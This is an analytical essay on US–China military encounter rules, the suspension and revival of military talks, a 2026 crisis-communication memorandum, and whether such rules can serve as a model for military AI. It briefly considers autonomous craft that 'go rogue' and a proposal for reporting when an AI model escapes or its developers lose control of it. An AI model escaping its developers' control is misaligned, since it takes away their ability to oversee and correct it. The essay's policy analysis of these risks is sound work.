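The fall is also a problem for Beijing's root-cause argument. Washington announced no cut in its patrols at Woodside, and by the Chinese count the flights over the South China Sea grew moderately between 2024 and 2025, so the danger did not simply follow the number of missions. A finer comparison isn't possible because the Chinese tally covers large aircraft over one sea, while the Pentagon's covers American aircraft across the region.

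Part of the pattern has more ordinary explanations. The Pentagon may have recorded incidents more carefully once they became a political issue, and the administration had just held a summit and had an interest in showing that it had worked.

The figures also cannot show what would have happened without rules. The peak might have been higher, or one of the 180 might have ended in a collision. None did, but there were also no collisions during intercepts between 2001 and 2014, when the two countries had no rules of conduct for aircraft. The absence of a collision is therefore not evidence that the rules worked. The annex may still have helped in ways that a count of bad encounters would miss, such as giving cautious pilots a standard to follow or squadron commanders a standard to use in training.

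The confidential files of the MMCA meetings probably contain better evidence. They could show whether pilots who knew the rules flew differently, or whether China's navy behaves better than its coast guard, which the rules don't cover.

### Who breaks off the talks

American analysts also judge Beijing's interest in safety by how it treats the talks. Erickson says the MMCA has mainly produced annual meetings and that many regard it as a "talk shop" where the same people repeat the same points. His stronger evidence is that Beijing cuts contact when tensions rise and talking matters most.

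He gives 2018 as an example. After a new American sanctions law took effect, China recalled the head of its navy from a symposium in the United States and withdrew its defence minister from a diplomatic and security dialogue. It also cancelled talks between the two countries' joint staffs and a Hong Kong visit by an American carrier group. It later reversed two of these decisions.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in August 2022, when China called off the MMCA meetings and other military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks were still suspended in June 2023, when China declined the ministers' meeting. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, called the refusal unfortunate (Yamaguchi 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*). The safety talks resumed in April 2024 (Baldor 2024, *US-Chinese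 military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*), but that November China refused another ministers' meeting, in Laos, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

All of these refusals followed American decisions on sanctions or Taiwan, and none was a response to a dangerous encounter. Beijing was using the talks to show displeasure with those decisions, which fits the Chinese habit of putting politics before procedure better than it fits a plan to keep air encounters dangerous. The refusals do disappoint a hope of Doshi's, who wrote in 2020 that Beijing had indicated it would stop making the military relationship depend on political ties.

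The interruption also offers a small test of the talks. The Pentagon's two-year count began in the autumn of 2021, while the MMCA was still meeting. The Pentagon reported that intercepts became less frequent after the Woodside summit, several months before the meetings resumed, so the MMCA did not cause the improvement.

China's record with crisis telephones is worse than its record with meetings. Negotiations on a defence telephone link took years and ended only in February 2008, according to an article in War on the Rocks. China then had up to 48 hours to answer a call. Erickson wrote in 2019 that there was no public evidence that anyone had used the link in a crisis, and that Chinese officials preferred to go through the US defence attaché's office in Beijing. He adds that the Chinese military turned down an annex on giving notice of ballistic missile launches and never published the Chinese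 text of the 2014 memoranda.

China may miss a call because of procedure rather than strategy. Erickson himself explains that Chinese officers have to wait for instructions from the central leadership before they speak to foreigners in a tense moment. Doshi notes that China rarely uses its crisis lines with India, Japan, the Philippines or Vietnam either, so the habit is not limited to its dealings with American patrols. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on years of simulations with Chinese participants, warns that American leaders may misread such delays.

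Washington has also limited contact. A law passed in 1999 bars military exchanges that would create a security risk by exposing any of twelve kinds of American operation to the Chinese military. The list includes surveillance and reconnaissance, which makes it harder for American officers to discuss the missions that Beijing wants to talk about, though the defence secretary can grant a waiver. Erickson defends the law but reports that the Pentagon wanted less contact with China than the law allowed. Doshi criticises Washington for cutting off exchanges at some times and being too eager for them at others.

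### The memorandum of 2026

Relations warmed again in late 2025. Pete Hegseth met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia and said afterwards that both sides had agreed to restart military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" (AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025)). By May 2026 the Pentagon was planning to send a delegation to Beijing to prepare for a visit by Hegseth (The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way* (2026)).

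The main result came in September, when Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that a release issued afterwards said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Unlike encounter rules, which govern how pilots fly, this agreement would cover what the two defence establishments do once something has gone wrong, which is where Erickson and Doshi find the existing mechanisms weakest.

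Officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of their crisis communications working group. The Pentagon sent its principal director for China, and a senior colonel led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Ten days later, a reporter asked the Chinese Defence Ministry about rumoured visits by Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific. The spokesman, Chen Xi, said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to a transcript published by Xinhua.

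At the MMCA session in Shanghai the following week, the two sides exchanged ideas on what the 2027 working group should cover, China Military Online reported, so the routine talks were running normally. Neither the official accounts of the November meetings nor the news from the Shenzhen summit that week announced a signing, and no public report of one had appeared by 21 November. The summit did produce an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

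In mid-November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations, while both sides tried to reach a deal before Shenzhen. The Russian magazine Profil relayed the report. The administration was certainly divided over China that week, but IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) described a split over access to advanced technology. It would be a guess to say that the same people were holding up the memorandum.

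If the Hong Kong paper's sources were right, Beijing was not the reluctant party in this negotiation, and it is too simple to say that Washington always wants guardrails and China always resists them. But this is a single case based on anonymous sources, and it concerns only willingness to sign. Erickson mostly complains about what China does after signing, and he would want to see a Chinese officer answer the phone during a crisis.

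Chinese enthusiasm for the memorandum would also be consistent with Doshi's thesis. A government that uses close passes to discourage patrols does not want a war over a pass that goes wrong, and it could want a reliable line to the Pentagon for that reason. Such enthusiasm would therefore be weak evidence of whether Beijing wants its pilots to keep their distance.

The revival is also fragile. Magnier (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties*, reported that analysts worried institutional channels were shrinking and diplomacy depended too heavily on the two presidents' rapport. Less than a year passed between the refusal in Laos and the agreement in Malaysia, and the encounter rules did not change in that time. Another arms sale to Taiwan could end the revival just as quickly, with or without a signed memorandum.

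## Whether encounter rules can serve as a model for military AI

American researchers proposed encounter rules for autonomous weapons well before the current US–China talks on AI. *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The worry is that autonomous systems don't interpret orders the way people do. A captain in disputed waters who is told to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" will usually work out what that means when something unexpected happens. An autonomous system follows its programming even when the result is not what its commander would want, so a rival who sees a drone do something aggressive cannot tell whether somebody ordered it.

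Part of this is out of date, because language models can now act on instructions about as broad as that one. But a foreign captain still cannot know how another navy's system will interpret its instructions, and the officers who sent the system may not know either.

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) turns the general idea into a list of amendments to the existing US–China rules. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, starts with an incident over the Black Sea in March 2023. A Russian fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of an American Predator drone and then struck it, and the Americans lost the drone. Shugart thinks the pilot's actions would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew.

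Shugart finds similar gaps in the US–China texts. The definitions in the 2014 memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the rules, commanders should not shine lights at the other side's bridge, but nothing discourages them from blinding a drone's sensors or jamming the link to its operator. The radio procedures depend on equipment that an uncrewed craft may not carry. The 2015 annex offers little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should avoid each other.

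Shugart describes three ways Washington could close these gaps. It could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could negotiate small revisions with Beijing. Or it could seek new commitments, including a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, a way to warn the other side that a craft has "gone rogue", and zones where such craft operate unarmed during a crisis. The unilateral declaration is the easiest to achieve because it requires nobody else's consent. But it would leave Chinese captains as free as before to jam or ram American drones, and Shugart concedes that it might make Beijing more suspicious.

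Neither proposal appears to have become policy. By late 2026 the two governments had not announced an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems or an extension of the 2014 memorandum to uncrewed ships.

The most recent American proposal is broader than earlier ones, but it calls for talks rather than a set of rules. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler made it in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. They want to start with nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans would always make the decision to use these weapons, and the paper proposes that experts work out what that means in practice. The talks would then extend to conventional forces and cover questions such as what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's autonomous ship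 collides with another's. Discussing such cases in advance would help each side tell an accident from an attack, and norms could come later.

Stokes and Remler expect two objections. Critics will say that talks encourage accommodation. Stokes and Remler reply that talks are also a way to deliver warnings. Sceptics will say that any agreement would bind the United States more than China, and will point to Beijing's poor compliance with a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Stokes and Remler answer that Washington already has a published policy on military AI, so its diplomats can speak with authority. This reply is weaker because the policy helps American diplomats explain what American forces do, while the sceptics are concerned about what Chinese forces would do after signing.

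### How China has responded

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that the Chinese military had refused to discuss military AI. In 2024 a Chinese officer argued that the risk came from American adoption of the technology. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has described the problem as a security dilemma, in which each country arms itself to feel safer but makes the other feel less safe.

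Despite the refusals, Chinese experts see risks in the technology. Sam Bresnick, an American researcher, found in 2024 that Chinese defence writers feared AI could cause a conflict to escalate. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun thinks both countries should consider how AI might benefit those systems and look for red lines that both can accept. Until officials are ready, scholars and retired officers could discuss how leaders make decisions in a crisis, which would be a slow way around the military's refusal.

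Only the officer's charge resembles the argument that American reconnaissance is the root cause of dangerous encounters. No Chinese official appears to have said that rules for military AI are of little use until the United States stops adopting it. The parallel is therefore an inference, and not an especially strong one. Beijing can ask an American patrol to move farther from China's coast, but AI has no location, and the Chinese military wants it too. Xiao's dilemma also fits the root-cause argument badly, because it takes two countries to create that dilemma.

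Beijing is more likely to extend its old argument against patrols to uncrewed ones. Chinese officials would still regard a drone off Hainan as close-in reconnaissance. If they suspect that safety rules make crewed patrols easier to continue, they have more reason to suspect this of drone patrols, because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crewed aircraft. This is again an inference from what they have said about patrols in general.

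### First illustration: an uncrewed ship meets a frigate

Suppose an uncrewed American vessel is crossing China's exclusive economic zone and a Chinese frigate approaches to inspect it. Shugart's amendments are meant for encounters like this.

Many of the conditions that encounter rules depend on are present. The two ships can observe each other, and both navies can later use radar and video to establish how close they came. The international collision regulations also tell ships how to keep clear of one another, although Shugart notes that they need amending to cover matters such as lights, sound signals and a remote operator's responsibility.

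Encounter rules assume that a ship's behaviour shows what its commander intends, which fails for uncrewed vessels. If an uncrewed American vessel suddenly turns towards a Chinese frigate, the frigate's captain cannot know whether an operator or the software turned it, or whether the control link failed. The captain may call on the radio and get no answer. Silence from a crewed warship would suggest something about its commander's attitude, but an uncrewed vessel may simply have no suitable radio.

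The existing rules also rely heavily on human judgement. CUES, for instance, leaves the safe distance to the commander. This vagueness helped diplomats agree on the text, but it makes the code hard to apply to uncrewed vessels. An engineer would have to either set a specific distance or train a system to judge it, and a Chinese captain who met the vessel would have no reason to trust that system's judgement.

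Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that responsibility need not depend on who or what was steering, because the two governments could agree that each answers for its own vessels. To clarify intent, Shugart proposes standard signals and a way to report a loss of control. The signals look useful, but a government could falsely report a loss of control after a deliberate manoeuvre had gone wrong. Shugart argues that countries with little trust in each other should concentrate on behaviour they can verify, and by that standard a rule about distance is better than a report about the state of the other side's software.

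Shugart also suggests that uncrewed craft could make a crisis easier to contain, because losing a machine arouses less emotion than losing a crew. The 2001 collision would have been a smaller crisis without a dead Chinese pilot and an American crew on Hainan. But this also makes harassment less risky. A captain who would never ram a ship with 200 sailors aboard might ram an empty one, and Shugart accepts that "bloodless violence" could increase. Militaries might therefore break rules for uncrewed craft more often than they break the present ones, with less at stake each time.

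On balance, encounter rules could cover this case if the two countries amended them. The remaining obstacle is China's long-standing objection to American military vessels in its exclusive economic zone, which better signals would not resolve.

### Second illustration: AI advice in a command post

Suppose an AI system in a command post sorts intelligence reports and recommends where to send forces, and an officer acts on its advice, which is wrong. Nearly everything that encounter rules rely on is missing here. The two countries' forces have not met, and the other country sees no act that it could compare with a rule. Even if one country's officers could watch the other's staff at work, the two militaries have no agreed standard for how a careful staff should use advice from a machine.

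In 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, wrongly indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. Schuler's headline (*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026) attributes the mistake to AI, whereas the Straits Times' summary says that an analyst misidentified the cargo, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed to the mistake.

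*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells CNN's story in more detail. In its version, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, and aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up.

A Chinese crew would have seen the Americans approaching, but not the report that prompted the approach. Rules on distance and signalling might have made a boarding less dangerous, but they could not have corrected the intelligence, because that required an American to check other Americans' work.

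Defenders can reply that encounter rules are only one kind of confidence-building measure. The 2021 CNAS report uses the term for a much wider range of steps, including exchanges of information and notifications. The two militaries could tell each other how they test AI systems before relying on them. This would be useful, but it would follow a different model from encounter rules. China can measure how far an American ship was from its frigate, but it has to rely on Washington's account of how a staff officer treated a chatbot's report. Shugart sensibly advises preferring what the other side can verify, but this excludes most of what matters in a command post.

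The two presidents' reported agreement on human involvement does not solve the problem either. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Lawder and Chiacu reported. The near-boarding would have met that condition. On CNN's account, people prepared the report and the operation, and they were still about to act on bad intelligence. The condition would also be met if a person approved a machine's recommendation without checking it.

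It is also unclear how far the two governments agree on what they pledged. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. He is referring to the safety risks of AI in general, and the account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is at least clearer, because it reserves a specific decision, whether to use those weapons, for people.

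### What the two governments have agreed

Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the 2026 summit on military AI, but they have made more progress with each other. aisafetychina (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to set up a dialogue between their governments, after two years without formal discussion of AI risks.

US and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced the session and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the governments confirmed the dialogue and added a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

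The American commitment appears in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese version. The two versions are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both say the two countries agreed "to establish" the channel, so it did not yet exist, and neither defines an incident.

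The quoted wording neither includes nor excludes military systems, but the surrounding evidence suggests that officials were not thinking of them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Chinese announcement lists the memorandum on military crisis communication as a separate item. Bessent, who speaks for the American side, runs the Treasury. In a speech on 10 November, he described a direct channel for serious incidents and said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

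*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November US–China AI dialogue by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk and on how to report it when a model escapes or its developers lose control of it. It also proposes reporting deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report. It does not mention weapons or command systems.

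The ship incident is the main reason to think the channel might have a military purpose. CNN published its report on 18 September, officials met for the trade talks two days later, and the announcement came on the 26th. Huxiu's commentator infers a connection from these dates but acknowledges that neither government has made one. The dates are weak evidence, because Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in May, four months before the CNN report.

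It is also uncertain whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November as planned. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue. AI came up at the summit, but it is unclear whether either government counted that conversation as the next round. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, published on 24 November, still listed the next session for November, with no indication that it had taken place.

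EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Huxiu's commentator adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. According to the commentator, China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The encounter rules left a similar question open by giving no figure for a safe distance.

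In both illustrations, American and Chinese officials would need to know which line to use. A collision with an uncrewed ship would seem to belong on the defence telephone link, and a runaway commercial model on the AI incident channel. A mistaken interception caused by a chatbot could go to either, and officials could lose hours deciding. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. So far, the officials talking about AI have mostly come from trade and finance, and they do not command the frigates or drones.
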